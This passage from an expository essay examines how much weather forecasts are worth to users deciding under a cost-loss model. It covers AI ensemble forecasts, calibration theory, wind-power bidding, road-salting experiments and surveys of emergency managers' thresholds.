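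If protection costs 10 instead, the same forecasts have a value of 0.6. This is the maximum, because value peaks where *C*/*L* equals the event's usual frequency, here 10%. At that ratio, always protecting and never protecting both cost 10 a day, so knowing the long-run frequency doesn't help the user choose between them. Users with a lower ratio already do fairly well by always protecting, and the 30 misses cost them more relative to the price of protection. When the ratio is higher, never protecting does fairly well and the 90 false alarms waste more money.

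The algebra confirms this. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster announced (70%), and *F* the share of uneventful days with a false alarm (90 out of 900, or 10%). With *r* for the cost-loss ratio, the definition of *V* becomes

$$V=1-F-(1-H)\,\frac{o}{1-o}\,\frac{1-r}{r}\quad (r\le o),\qquad V=H-F\,\frac{1-o}{o}\,\frac{r}{1-r}\quad (r\ge o).$$

The value rises with *r* up to *r* = *o* and falls beyond that. At *r* = *o*, both formulas give *H* − *F* = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

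The table also shows which users should ignore the forecasts. High wind followed 70 of the 160 announcements (44%), so anyone whose cost-loss ratio is above 44% should not protect even after an announcement. It also followed 30 of the 840 forecasts of no high wind (3.6%), so anyone whose ratio is below 3.6% should protect even when no high wind is forecast. The forecasts are useful only to people whose ratio lies between these two figures.

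### Why probabilities serve more users

Suppose the forecaster had calibrated probabilities all along and was announcing high wind whenever the chance was at least 25%:

| Forecast probability | Days | Days with high wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 |
| 10% | 240 | 24 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 |
| 75% | 60 | 45 |

If the forecaster publishes the probabilities, each user can apply their own threshold. The relative economic values are then:

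| Cost-loss ratio | Yes-or-no forecast | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.73 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The users with ratios of 10% and 20% gain nothing, because the forecaster's cutoff already suited them. The other users all gain, and the probabilities have some value for any ratio between 1% and 75%.

The same figures show what an acceptable-risk rule costs. Suppose the user with a cost-loss ratio of 20% adopts a limit of 5% and so protects on all 400 days with a forecast of 10% or more. The number of unprotected storms falls from 30 to 6, but the average expense rises from 6.2 to 8.6 a day and the value falls from 0.48 to 0.18. Over the 1,000 days, the limit costs the user an extra 2,400, or 100 for each additional storm covered.

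ECMWF's forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 show a similar pattern. Richardson examined forecasts made five days ahead for more than 1 millimetre of rain in a day over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The single control run had no value for users with cost-loss ratios below about 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities had more value than the control run for every user. But the calculation assumed that users picked the threshold that turned out best for them over that same winter. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, part of an Australian weather research centre's guide to checking forecasts, calls this the potential value. Users who choose a threshold from past forecasts and apply it to new ones may save less, because the weather changes or the past record is too short.

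Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, ran a stricter test in which each simulated user protected whenever the forecast probability reached *C*/*L*. They started from Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into a single forecast, and added random variation to make an ensemble of 49. They compared the two on 2018 events such as a temperature in the top or bottom 10% for the place. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. Ten days ahead, the highest value for any user was 0.07 with the single forecast and 0.32 with the ensemble.

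Part of this gain did not come from using probabilities, because the extra training also made the ensemble's average forecast 11% more accurate than the original. The ensemble also did not benefit every user. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the ensemble had value for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25 and the single forecast for ratios from 0.08 to 0.28, so a user with a ratio of 0.27 was better off with the single forecast. The station ensemble's members were too close together, which made its probabilities poorly calibrated, and users who take such probabilities at face value can end up worse off.

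The range of ratios matters because real users' ratios seem to be low. Richardson collected published estimates: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For events as common as those in the 2018 test, the raisin and orchard growers would have gained nothing from the single forecast.

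Users with very low ratios also need large ensembles. Raw probabilities from 51 runs come in steps of about 2%, too coarse for a user with a threshold of 1%. In Richardson's idealised calculations, increasing the ensemble from 10 to 50 members helped all users. For an event that happens on 1% of days, users with low ratios could still gain from ensembles of several hundred members.

### Rankings that change with the decision

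Forecasters usually summarize their performance in one score, which can hide how much the value varies between users. The Brier skill score, for example, measures how much a forecaster's probabilities reduce the squared error compared with always giving the long-run frequency. Richardson notes that it equals the overall value for a group of users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. ECMWF's forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but their relative economic value was about 0.6 for users with cost-loss ratios near 2%.

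Kornelius Raeth and Nicole Ludwig tested whether general scores can show which of two forecasts a user should choose. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, they compared forecasts for Europe in 2021 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen. Simulated growers used the forecasts to decide whether to protect their plants from frost. The growers differed in the temperature that killed their plants, from −4 °C to 4 °C, and in how much worse a missed frost was than needless protection.

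The two ensembles had about the same general score 15 days ahead, but growers' costs differed. Costs were up to 15% lower with the AI ensemble than with ECMWF's for plants that only a hard frost would kill, and up to 11% higher for plants that die in milder cold. In a similar test on protecting people from heat, the AI ensemble lowered costs by up to 9% at high temperatures ten days ahead, and did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

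In a third test, a wind farm chose how much power to promise, and the two ensembles gave nearly the same costs. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as a general score does. A grower's decision depends only on temperatures near the one that kills the plants, where a forecaster that is good on average can still be poor.

The 15% and 11% are the extremes across many hypothetical growers in one year, so a single user should expect a smaller difference. The researchers also judged the two ensembles against different weather records. They compared the AI ensemble with the reconstruction of past weather it was trained on, and ECMWF's ensemble with the centre's own analysis, so some of the differences may come from the records.

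The frost test used the temperature at midnight UTC, but a grower needs to know the lowest temperature of the night. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) explain that the lowest of a few readings can never be below the true minimum and is usually above it, so growers who rely on it will protect their plants too rarely. Their model, built at the forecasting company Salient, forecasts the daily minimum directly.

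Raeth and Ludwig also measured decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021. A forecast is decision-calibrated for a user if the average loss the user expects equals the average loss that follows. The difference between the two is the cost gap. For the town whose 30% forecasts came true only 10% of the time, the gap was 35,000 − 25,000 = 10,000 euros.

Decision calibration is easier to achieve than ordinary calibration. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance on half of a set of days and 50% on the other half, when the true chance is 40% on all of them. The probabilities are wrong, but the town warns on all of these days and its expected losses are correct on average.

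Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the gaps, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel out. The problem with this method is that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a gap. On a 30% day the town expects to lose 35,000 euros, but it will actually lose either 70,000 or 20,000. An action with the same loss whatever happens has no gap. Switching off the turbines in the wind-farm test was one such action, and it often had the smallest expected loss at long range, which made the gaps there look small. The costs themselves are a better guide for choosing a forecast.

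All the loss functions in these tests were invented, because Raeth and Ludwig could not find a weather decision already written as a cost function. They suggest that real ones may be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. This gives Raftery's doubts some support, but Raeth and Ludwig seem to have missed a few. The published cost-loss ratios for raisins and road gritting are simple cost functions, and market prices supply one for electricity trading.

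### One forecast for users with unknown losses

Forecasters can't tailor forecasts to their users' losses without knowing those losses. Rauba and colleagues say they train their model on a general score, and neither observe users' utilities nor optimise them directly. Theorists have therefore asked how well a single forecast can serve every possible user.

If a forecast is perfectly calibrated, the expected-loss rule is the best way to use it. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the reverse also holds, so a forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when no user, whatever their losses, could gain by consistently swapping one action for another. Suppose a forecaster always gives either a 20% or an 80% chance of rain, and a walker takes an umbrella when the chance is above 50%. If it rained on 60% of the days with a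 20% forecast, the walker would gain by taking the umbrella on those days.

The largest such gain for any user, with losses kept within a fixed range, is therefore a natural measure of miscalibration, but nobody can estimate it reliably from an archive. If each forecast probability occurs only once (31.2% one day, 31.3% another), a user looking back could match each one to its outcome and appear to have made large mistakes, even if the forecaster was perfect and the record very long. Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by having users round the probabilities before acting on them. Each rounded value then covers many days, so a record of reasonable length is enough to estimate the remaining regret.

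U-calibration is a weaker guarantee that a forecaster can achieve even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern. A user's regret is their total loss over a series of forecasts minus the total they would have had if the forecaster had repeated the best single probability every time. If losses are bounded, a U-calibrated forecaster makes the average regret per forecast shrink towards zero for every user at once. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) credits Kleinberg and colleagues with proving in 2023 that this is possible. Total regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts. Ignoring a constant factor, it is at most about 100 after 10,000 forecasts, or 0.01 per forecast, and 0.001 per forecast after a million.

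The best single probability to forecast every time is the event's actual frequency, and that forecast has a relative economic value of zero. U-calibration therefore means that, in the long run, no user's value falls much below zero. The yes-or-no wind forecasts, read as probabilities of 0% and 100%, fail this test for the users whose thresholds are 2% and 50%.

A forecaster who announces the average of the outcomes so far can pass for some users, but some sequences of outcomes can repeatedly put that average on the wrong side of a user's threshold. Frongillo and colleagues solve this problem by adding a small amount of random noise to the average. Their method keeps regret close to the square-root limit for every user. For users whose losses change smoothly with the forecast, such as those who care about squared error, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts.

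A forecast made from a running average and some noise contains almost no information about tomorrow. U-calibration protects users from being misled but doesn't guarantee them any savings. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a higher standard. An omnipredictor must serve each user nearly as well as the best rule for that user in a chosen set, which can include rules based on the season or the wind direction. The method of Bechavod and colleagues for users with long-term limits belongs to this line of work.

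### Bidding wind power

A wind farm sells tomorrow's electricity in today's auction, before it knows how hard the wind will blow, and the losses from its decision are partly public. It later settles the difference between what it promised and what it produced. Under a two-price system, it sells any surplus for less than the auction price and buys any shortage for more.

*Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) calculates the penalties from these prices. Suppose the auction price is 50 euros per megawatt-hour, a surplus earns 40 and a shortage costs 80. The farm loses 10 euros on each megawatt-hour of surplus, compared with selling it in the auction, and 30 euros on each megawatt-hour of shortage. As with the salt order, the best amount to sell in the auction is a quantile of the forecast, here the 10/(10 + 30) = 25% quantile of the farm's production.

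Suppose the farm is equally likely to produce 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 megawatt-hours. Its best offer is 40, which has an average penalty of 360 euros. Offering 60, the mean and the median, has an average penalty of 480 euros.

Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, replayed a year of bidding by a wind farm in the Dutch electricity market. More accurate single-valued forecasts reduced the penalties for delivering more or less energy than the farm had bid, and bids based on the full probability distribution raised revenue further. Their method also accounts for a producer's sensitivity to the penalties, so a cautious producer can bid differently from one who cares only about average revenue.

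Many European markets have since moved to a single balancing price, under which a farm can gain from a surplus or a shortage that helps the grid. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, show that the quantile rule no longer applies. If *D* is the expected auction price, *B* the expected balancing price and *q* the amount offered, then

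$$\text{expected revenue}=(D-B)\,q+\text{a constant}.$$

When *D* is higher than *B*, every extra unit offered raises expected revenue, so the farm should offer its full capacity even on a calm day. Otherwise it should offer nothing. The production forecast doesn't affect the decision.

The formula assumes that the farm is too small to affect prices. A large offshore farm that promises its full capacity and produces little can push the grid into a shortage and raise the price it has to pay. Bruninx and colleagues replayed the first half of 2024 for a Belgian offshore farm, using the actual balancing offers to estimate how its bids would have moved the price. With this effect included, the all-or-nothing strategy lost money over the period, and a replay with fixed prices badly understated its risk.

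They got better results by requiring the expected squared difference between the offer and the production to stay below a set level, as in an acceptable-risk rule. In practice, this limit keeps the offer within a certain distance of the average forecast. The strategy still earned more than offering the average forecast. The gain is an upper bound, since the simulated farm knew the actual prices when it chose between a high and a low offer.

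A live competition avoided such advantages. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports on teams that forecast and traded the output of 3.6 gigawatts of British wind and solar power every day for three months. The teams submitted quantile forecasts and bids for the following day. Trades used real market prices and included a charge for moving the balancing price. Teams with better forecasts generally earned more, but some earned much more or less than the quality of their forecasts would suggest.

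Only three teams gained more than £500,000 by departing from their median forecast to take advantage of prices. Browell and colleagues estimate that a team would have needed forecasts more than 10% better to earn as much. One of the three, GEB, forecast the gap between the two prices and chose the bid with the highest expected revenue. The winners, SVK, trained a model on past data to predict the best bid directly, without working out an expected loss for each option. The team in second place mostly bid its median forecast. Its unusual AI weather model may have helped, because its errors were less likely to coincide with the errors of other wind producers, which drive the balancing price.

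The winning team earned £88.8 million. Bidding a perfect production forecast would have earned £92.0 million, and perfect bids, which require knowing prices as well as production, would have earned £105.2 million. Better use of the same forecasts could therefore capture only part of the difference. The winners also accepted more risk. They lost at least £591 in each of their worst 5% of half-hours, compared with £43 for the runners-up, and a trader with a strict limit on value at risk might have had to reject their strategy.

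The competition included problems that a cleaned archive can leave out. A cable fault had cut the main wind farm's output, and the organisers restarted the contest after realising that neither they nor the teams had been following the public notices about it. On 23 March the farm shut down for seven hours because prices were negative, which no team had predicted. Of the 66 teams that submitted at least one entry, 24 finished, and most of the others left after a poor start. The results therefore describe the more successful and persistent traders.

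### Users who depart from the rule

The competition's teams made real choices, but researchers programmed the decisions of the growers and wind farms in the replays. An archive contains the forecasts and the weather, but not what people did in response. A replay therefore can't show whether people would follow the expected-loss rule or whether they know their own threshold.

The invented wind forecasts show how much the choice of threshold could matter. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 5% gets a relative economic value of 0.53 by protecting at every forecast of 10% or more, but 0.27 by waiting for 25%. If the user waits for 75%, they pay for protection on 60 days and suffer 55 storms unprotected. This costs an average of 5.8 a day, more than the 5 a day for protecting every day.

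## Experiments and surveys of forecast users

Experiments can show whether people follow the expected-loss rule when the researcher gives them a calibrated forecast and a table of monetary losses. The researcher compares each choice with the one that has the lowest expected loss. These experiments can't show whether people have a loss function of their own, which Raftery doubted, because the researcher supplies one. In surveys, researchers can ask people about their own thresholds and losses, but the stakes are hypothetical, so respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

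### The road-salting task

In 2006 Roulston and colleagues published an experiment in which each participant runs a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Every day the participant reads a forecast and decides whether to pay for salt. Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington adapted the task. LeClerc (2014) reported a series of experiments with it in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

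In the first experiment, 304 students each decided whether to salt roads on 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads cost $6,000, so the cost-loss ratio was one-sixth, or 16.7%. Forecasts gave the chance of freezing in whole percentages, so the best policy was to salt whenever that chance was 17% or more.

LeClerc took real forecasts for two cities in Washington State and randomly generated the temperatures that followed, keeping the probabilities calibrated. One group of participants saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. The other three groups also saw either the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or a computer's advice on whether to salt, which followed the 17% threshold. For half of the 120 days, LeClerc doubled the forecasts' typical error. Some participants began with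 the accurate forecasts and others with the inaccurate ones.

LeClerc scored each decision by its expected loss, so luck did not affect the score. Leaving the roads untreated at a 40% chance of freezing counted as a $2,400 loss, even if the night turned out mild. The shortfall in the table below is how much more the average participant lost per day than someone who always made the best decision. The last two columns cover accurate forecasts close to the threshold, with a chance of freezing between 10% and 23%.

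| What participants saw | Average shortfall per day | Salted just below the threshold | Did not salt just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

The groups that saw percentages or frequencies did reliably better than the group that saw only the temperature. The effect of advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

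Showing percentages reduced needless salting from 30% to 10% of the days just below the threshold. Just above the threshold, participants who saw a percentage left the roads untreated on 65% of days, and the percentages did not make them more careful. The benefit came from days with a higher chance of freezing. When the forecasts became less accurate and the chance of freezing rose, participants who saw percentages or frequencies salted more often, and the others salted less often.

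These results come from the 150 participants who began with the accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who began with the inaccurate ones, the format made no significant difference. This second group also trusted the accurate forecasts less when they later saw them and made worse decisions with them, with a shortfall of $169 a day compared with $111 for the first group. The benefit of probabilities may therefore depend on a user's early experience with the forecaster.

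### Why participants gambled

LeClerc explains the risk-taking with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It predicts that people will often gamble when every option is a loss, and here the choice is between a certain loss of $1,000 and a possible loss of $6,000. Participants may also have come to expect freezes less often than the forecasts implied, because freezes were infrequent.

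The payment may have encouraged gambling too. Participants received $1 in cash for every $1,000 above $24,000 left in their budget at the end. Somebody who salted every day finished with exactly $24,000 and earned nothing. A participant whose budget had fallen behind that pace could earn money only by leaving the roads untreated and hoping for mild weather, and nobody could lose real money. LeClerc left the last month out of the analysis because many participants had run out of budget by then. All the groups were paid the same way, so the payment does not explain the differences between them, but it weakens the evidence that people naturally take too many risks when facing losses.

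The average participant in every group would have had a smaller expected loss by ignoring the forecasts and salting every day. With the inaccurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so salting every day was the best policy. With the accurate ones, the best policy had an expected loss of $924 a day, compared with $1,000 for salting every day. Averaged over both, the expected loss from salting every day was $38 a day above that of the best policy, compared with $205 for the most successful group.

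The accurate forecasts had a relative economic value of about 0.10 for a perfect player. For the average participant, the value was about −0.02 with frequencies and −0.08 with only the temperature. Even a perfect player gained little because all the forecasts were for lows between 32 °F and 37 °F, which left out the many winter nights when the decision is obvious.

*Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of the weather experiments, is more encouraging. It notes that earlier psychologists compared people's decisions with a rational standard, whereas the weather researchers compare people who have probabilities with people who don't. LeClerc's participants did clearly better with probabilities than without, though their decisions were still far from the expected-loss rule.

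After the task, LeClerc asked the participants how they had decided. Of the 155 who had seen percentages or frequencies, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Another 34 said they salted when the chance of freezing reached some cutoff, and most of the rest gave no clear rule. The average cutoff was about 31% for those who saw percentages and 27% for those who saw frequencies. Acting at 30% implies that the penalty is 3.3 times the cost of salting, but in the task it was six times the cost.

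Raftery's main explanation for why so few people use the expected-loss rule was that they don't know their losses. These participants had both figures, but those who described a rule had mostly picked a probability that seemed high enough to act on. Finding the correct threshold takes a single division, but people have to realise that they need to divide the two numbers.

*Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) supports this reading. In three more studies with the task, people with better number skills made better decisions when the forecasts included numerical probabilities, and no group did substantially worse with them. When Grounds considered number skills alone, they helped with every forecast format. These skills may therefore matter as much for finding a good strategy as for understanding the forecast.

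*Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* (Simianu, Grounds and colleagues, 2016) gave a 60-day version of the salting task to 462 undergraduates, medical students and doctors. The average expected loss was $1,017 a day with percentages and $1,066 without them. LeClerc's figures for the accurate forecasts were almost the same, at $1,015 and $1,064. The agreement is reassuring, but LeClerc and Joslyn worked on both studies, and both studies paid participants only for balances above what salting every day would leave. The medical participants made better decisions than the undergraduates and gained less from the percentages, $33 a day compared with $64.

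The same people also answered medical questions, such as whether to order a test that was not strictly necessary. Their willingness to take risks with road salt did not predict their medical choices. Researchers therefore can't assume that a person's attitude to risk, measured in a game about money, applies to decisions about patients.

### Advice instead of probabilities

Many warning services tell people what to do without giving the probability. The computer in LeClerc's first experiment did this too. Following its advice would have led to the best decision every day, but participants followed it for an average of three days. During the accurate half of the task, it recommended salting on 42 of 60 days, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights.

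LeClerc next tried explaining the advice to 169 new participants. Some read the calculation, including the break-even point of 16.67%. Others read a comparison to tossing a coin and an explanation that accepting some needless salting pays off in the long run because the penalty is so large. Neither explanation raised trust or reduced the average loss compared with unexplained advice.

Participants who had read the calculation, which spelled out the expected-loss rule, still left the roads untreated on 48% of the days just above the threshold, compared with 52% for participants who saw only the temperature. But those who read the calculation never saw the chance of freezing on any particular day, so they had to trust that the computer was applying the rule correctly.

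A third experiment, with 178 participants, combined advice with probabilities. The average expected loss was $1,034 a day with advice and percentages, $1,054 with advice and frequencies, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. LeClerc concluded that the combination preserved the advantages of both and reduced risk-taking at low probabilities. The figures don't support the conclusion about risk-taking. Just above the threshold, participants left the roads untreated on 60% of days with advice and percentages, 51% with advice and frequencies, and 55% with the temperature alone. No group saw probabilities without advice, so the experiment can't show what the advice added.

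*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes an experiment that did separate the two. Participants in a simple game could pay to avoid a risk or accept it, with the help of probabilities, a firm recommendation or both. Recommendations were better at keeping people to the action that would be best without any forecast. Probabilities were better at getting people to depart from that action when the forecast justified it, because a recommendation sounds certain and loses credibility after a false alarm. Forecasts with both had most of the benefits of each. As in LeClerc's experiment, explaining how the recommendation followed from the risk was a poor substitute for giving the risk.

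LeClerc's results only partly fit this pattern. Freezing was common enough that salting was the best action without a forecast, so plain advice to salt should have worked well. It helped a little in the second experiment, where participants given unexplained advice left the roads untreated on 43% of the days just above the threshold, compared with 52% for those given only the temperature. In the first experiment, both groups left the roads untreated on 51% of those days.

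### Are false alarms the problem?

As with the bridge closures, the best advice on salting produces many false alarms. A service could advise action less often to keep its users' trust, but it would then miss more events. LeClerc tested this trade-off with 388 students in a 60-day game, where a $5,000 penalty made 20% the best threshold for salting. The computer recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the temperature and the advice, and others also saw the chance of freezing.

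The temperature fell to freezing or below on 18 of the 60 nights:

| Computer's threshold | Days it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Expected loss per day, advice only | Expected loss per day, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

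Participants given only the temperature had an expected loss of $1,084 a day. The best policy had an expected loss of $920, and salting every day cost $1,000, as before.

The computer with a 10% threshold recommended salting almost every day, and participants who saw only its advice did no better than those who had none. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms, but the expected loss fell by only $16, too little to distinguish from chance. Showing the probability of freezing alongside the advice, at the 20% threshold, reduced the expected loss by $59 and made participants more likely to follow the advice.

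A threshold of 40% produced bad advice. Following it exactly would have led to an expected loss of $1,138 a day, and participants did better by sometimes ignoring it. Yet they reported at least as much trust in the forecasts as participants with the correct 20% threshold. *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* describes the general difficulty of distinguishing information that reduces uncertainty from information that only makes people feel confident. A forecast service that measured its success by its users' trust could choose the wrong threshold.

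LeClerc's experiment tested only a narrow range of false alarm rates, from 53% to 68% of the recommendations to salt, so it can't show how people would respond to a service whose warnings usually came true. Participants also saw all 60 forecasts in one sitting, and a false alarm cost them only game money, whereas a real one may force people to evacuate their homes.

### Thresholds in surveys of the public

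Morss, Lazo and Demuth, in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, put similar decisions to about 1,500 Americans in an online survey in November 2006. Some respondents imagined managing a reservoir that would flood a town after four inches of rain, and others imagined growing fruit that a frost would ruin. Either event would cause $100,000 in damage. Protection cost $10,000 for some respondents and $20,000 for others, so they would minimize expected loss by protecting when the probability of damage exceeded 10% or 20%, respectively. Each respondent saw nine forecasts in random order and said whether they would pay for protection after each one.

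Four of the forecasts gave a chance of the damaging event. The researchers removed 232 people who had given the same answer to all nine forecasts. The rest divided as follows:

| Lowest forecast chance at which they would protect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 36% |
| Would not protect even at 40% | 23% |
| Protected at a lower chance but not at a higher one | 15% |

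At a 20% chance, the expected damage is $20,000, which is at least as much as protection costs, but 59% of respondents would not pay for it. Someone who protects at 40% but not at 20% is acting as if the damage were between 2.5 and 5 times the cost of protection, although the survey put the damage at 5 or 10 times the cost. Like LeClerc's students, most of these respondents wanted a higher chance before paying for protection than the rule requires.

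Doubling the cost of protection hardly changed the answers, which is hard to reconcile with people weighing costs against losses. *Examining the use of weather forecasts in decision scenarios* (2010), which reports the survey, concludes that most respondents did not follow the simplest cost-loss model. But the researchers mention two other possible reasons why the cost had so little effect. Each respondent saw only one cost, so they could not compare it with a higher or lower one, and nobody paid anything.

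The answers to single-valued forecasts were sensible, because people evidently treat a single temperature as uncertain and allow for some error. When the forecast low was 33 °F, one degree above the damaging temperature, 72% of the fruit growers would have protected their crop. At 35 °F, 35% would have. LeClerc's students also allowed for error, and the most common cutoff among those who mentioned a temperature was 34 °F. An experiment that compares probability forecasts with single-valued forecasts therefore compares the forecaster's estimate of the uncertainty with the user's own guess.

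Morss and colleagues also asked about thresholds without mentioning money, which comes closer to asking about people's own losses. About half of the respondents said how likely rain would have to be for them to move a picnic indoors, and the others said how likely a freeze would have to be for them to cover their garden plants. Thresholds varied widely from person to person. On average, people would cover their plants at a lower probability than they would move a picnic. The garden answers also had small clusters at 10% and 100%, the lowest and highest options.

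Such a threshold is informative about a person's losses only if they understood the question. Someone who would cover the plants only at 100% may not care about them, may find covering them a great nuisance, or may have misread the question. Rodwell and colleagues learned more from their beachgoers and campers by asking them to explain their answers.

Berlin residents said they would protect plants at a lower probability of frost when the potential losses were greater. In a survey in spring 2014, 1,342 residents imagined owning a garden centre with plants outside and said how likely frost would have to be for them to move the plants into the greenhouse. The average threshold was 46% for a slight frost, 40% for a slight frost when the plants were valuable, 39% for a severe frost, and 36% for a severe frost when the plants were valuable. These averages exclude people who would not have moved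 the plants at any probability, 23% of respondents for a slight frost and 12% for a severe one.

The thresholds fell as the possible loss rose, as the expected-loss rule predicts, even though nobody had given the losses a monetary value. The Berliners answered all four questions in a row, which drew their attention to the differences between them. People may know that one loss is larger than another without having a stable figure for either. The Berliners' answers also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 24 to 31 percentage points, so a warning service that used the average threshold would suit few of them.

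### What emergency managers report

German emergency staff act on forecasts professionally, but their thresholds for action were neither lower nor more consistent than those of non-professionals. Among 161 people from fire brigades and other agencies, fewer than one in ten would start preparing for a violent storm forecast for the next day if its probability was 40% or lower. No more than 37% chose the same threshold.

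A threshold of 50% implies that being unprepared for a violent storm is only as bad as preparing for one that does not come, which is hard to believe. Thresholds may be this high because the staff expected a better forecast before they had to act. They may also be high because the agency pays for needless preparation, while residents suffer most of the harm from a missed storm, and much of that harm has no price.

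American emergency managers often use thresholds in units other than probability, like temperature. The WxEM Project's *Wave 6*, a survey of more than 230 of them, asked whether their jurisdictions had fixed weather thresholds for decisions, such as opening warming shelters when the forecast low is 32 °F or below and cooling shelters when the high is above 100 °F. A manager can apply such a rule without a probability or a loss table, but the rule does not account for forecast uncertainty. If a forecast of 34 °F could easily be wrong by three degrees, the shelters may be closed on a freezing night. Only seven respondents answered the question about why they did not use the National Weather Service's probabilities, so managers do not seem to avoid probabilities on principle.

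In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues tested whether the wording of a problem affected the choices of 231 county emergency managers in the United States. In one question, a flood threatened 100 homes. Some managers chose between a plan that would certainly save 25 homes and a plan with a 25% chance of saving all of them and a 75% chance of saving none, and 65% took the certain plan. Other managers read the same two plans described by the number of homes destroyed, so the certain plan meant losing 75 homes, and only 9% chose that plan. The results were almost the same when the flood threatened 500 homes.

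Both plans leave an average of 25 homes standing, so someone whose loss is proportional to the number of homes destroyed could choose either. But the managers' choices depended on whether the question mentioned the homes saved or the homes destroyed. This is a problem for the expected-loss rule, which uses a loss table with one figure for losing 75 homes. An analyst who tried to work out that figure from the managers' choices would get a different result from each version of the question.

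Another question concerned a seasonal flood forecast for a community of 1,000 homes. When the forecast was that "1 out of every 10 homes" could be severely damaged or destroyed, 68% of managers rated themselves more than somewhat likely to activate a costly emergency plan. When it was a "0.1 probability" that homes could be damaged, 39% did. Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two as numerically equivalent and attribute the difference to difficulty with numbers, but some of it may come from managers correctly reading the forecasts as different risks. "1 out of every 10 homes" could mean that about 100 homes would be lost, and "0.1 probability" could mean a 10% chance of losing many more.

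The same researchers asked managers how they would feel about their job security after a decision that turned out to be wrong. Of those who imagined ignoring a forecast before a destructive flood, 64% gave answers at the worried end of the scale, compared with 18% of those who imagined taking costly action before a flood that never came. The managers evidently thought a miss would be worse for them than a false alarm.

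These answers show which error the managers feared more, but not by how much, so they do not give a threshold. A manager's job is only a small part of what the county could lose. Managers who act on their own losses may evacuate people more readily than the county's losses justify, or less readily when their superiors complain about wasted money.

The managers also said how a false alarm would affect their willingness to act on a similar forecast. Only 18% thought they would be less willing, but 48% of those who answered about an unnamed manager in another county thought that person would be less willing. People may underestimate the effect of false alarms on themselves or want to appear steadier than their colleagues. Either would be a reason for caution about surveys that ask people to predict their own behaviour.

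Road agencies make decisions like those in LeClerc's task, but without a table of losses. According to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), budgets largely determine many decisions about treating roads, and some agencies prefer a forecast without probabilities because they will treat the roads if there is any chance of precipitation. A miss would have such severe consequences for these agencies that the exact probability hardly matters. Their threshold for treating roads is very low, whereas the students were reluctant to salt.

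Researchers have found it hard to put figures on such decisions. Nath (2001) described an attempt to estimate the value of better forecasts to road transport in the northeastern United States. It failed because the necessary data on forecasts and their use were not available, and Nath called for collecting them systematically over many years. Some ratios have been published, such as the one for gritting roads that Richardson collected, but an agency that wanted to calculate its own would first have to start recording what its decisions cost.

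## How warning and forecast services decide

An amber warning goes to everyone in the county, whatever each of them stands to lose. The warning service can choose one probability threshold for everyone, or it can publish the probability and let people choose their own.

### The Met Office matrix

The Met Office issues severe weather warnings in four colours. Green means no severe weather, yellow means "be aware", amber "be prepared" and red "take action". The colour comes from a matrix of the weather's impact and likelihood. Impact runs from very low to high, and likelihood has four bands: below 20%, 20–40%, 40–60% and above 60%.

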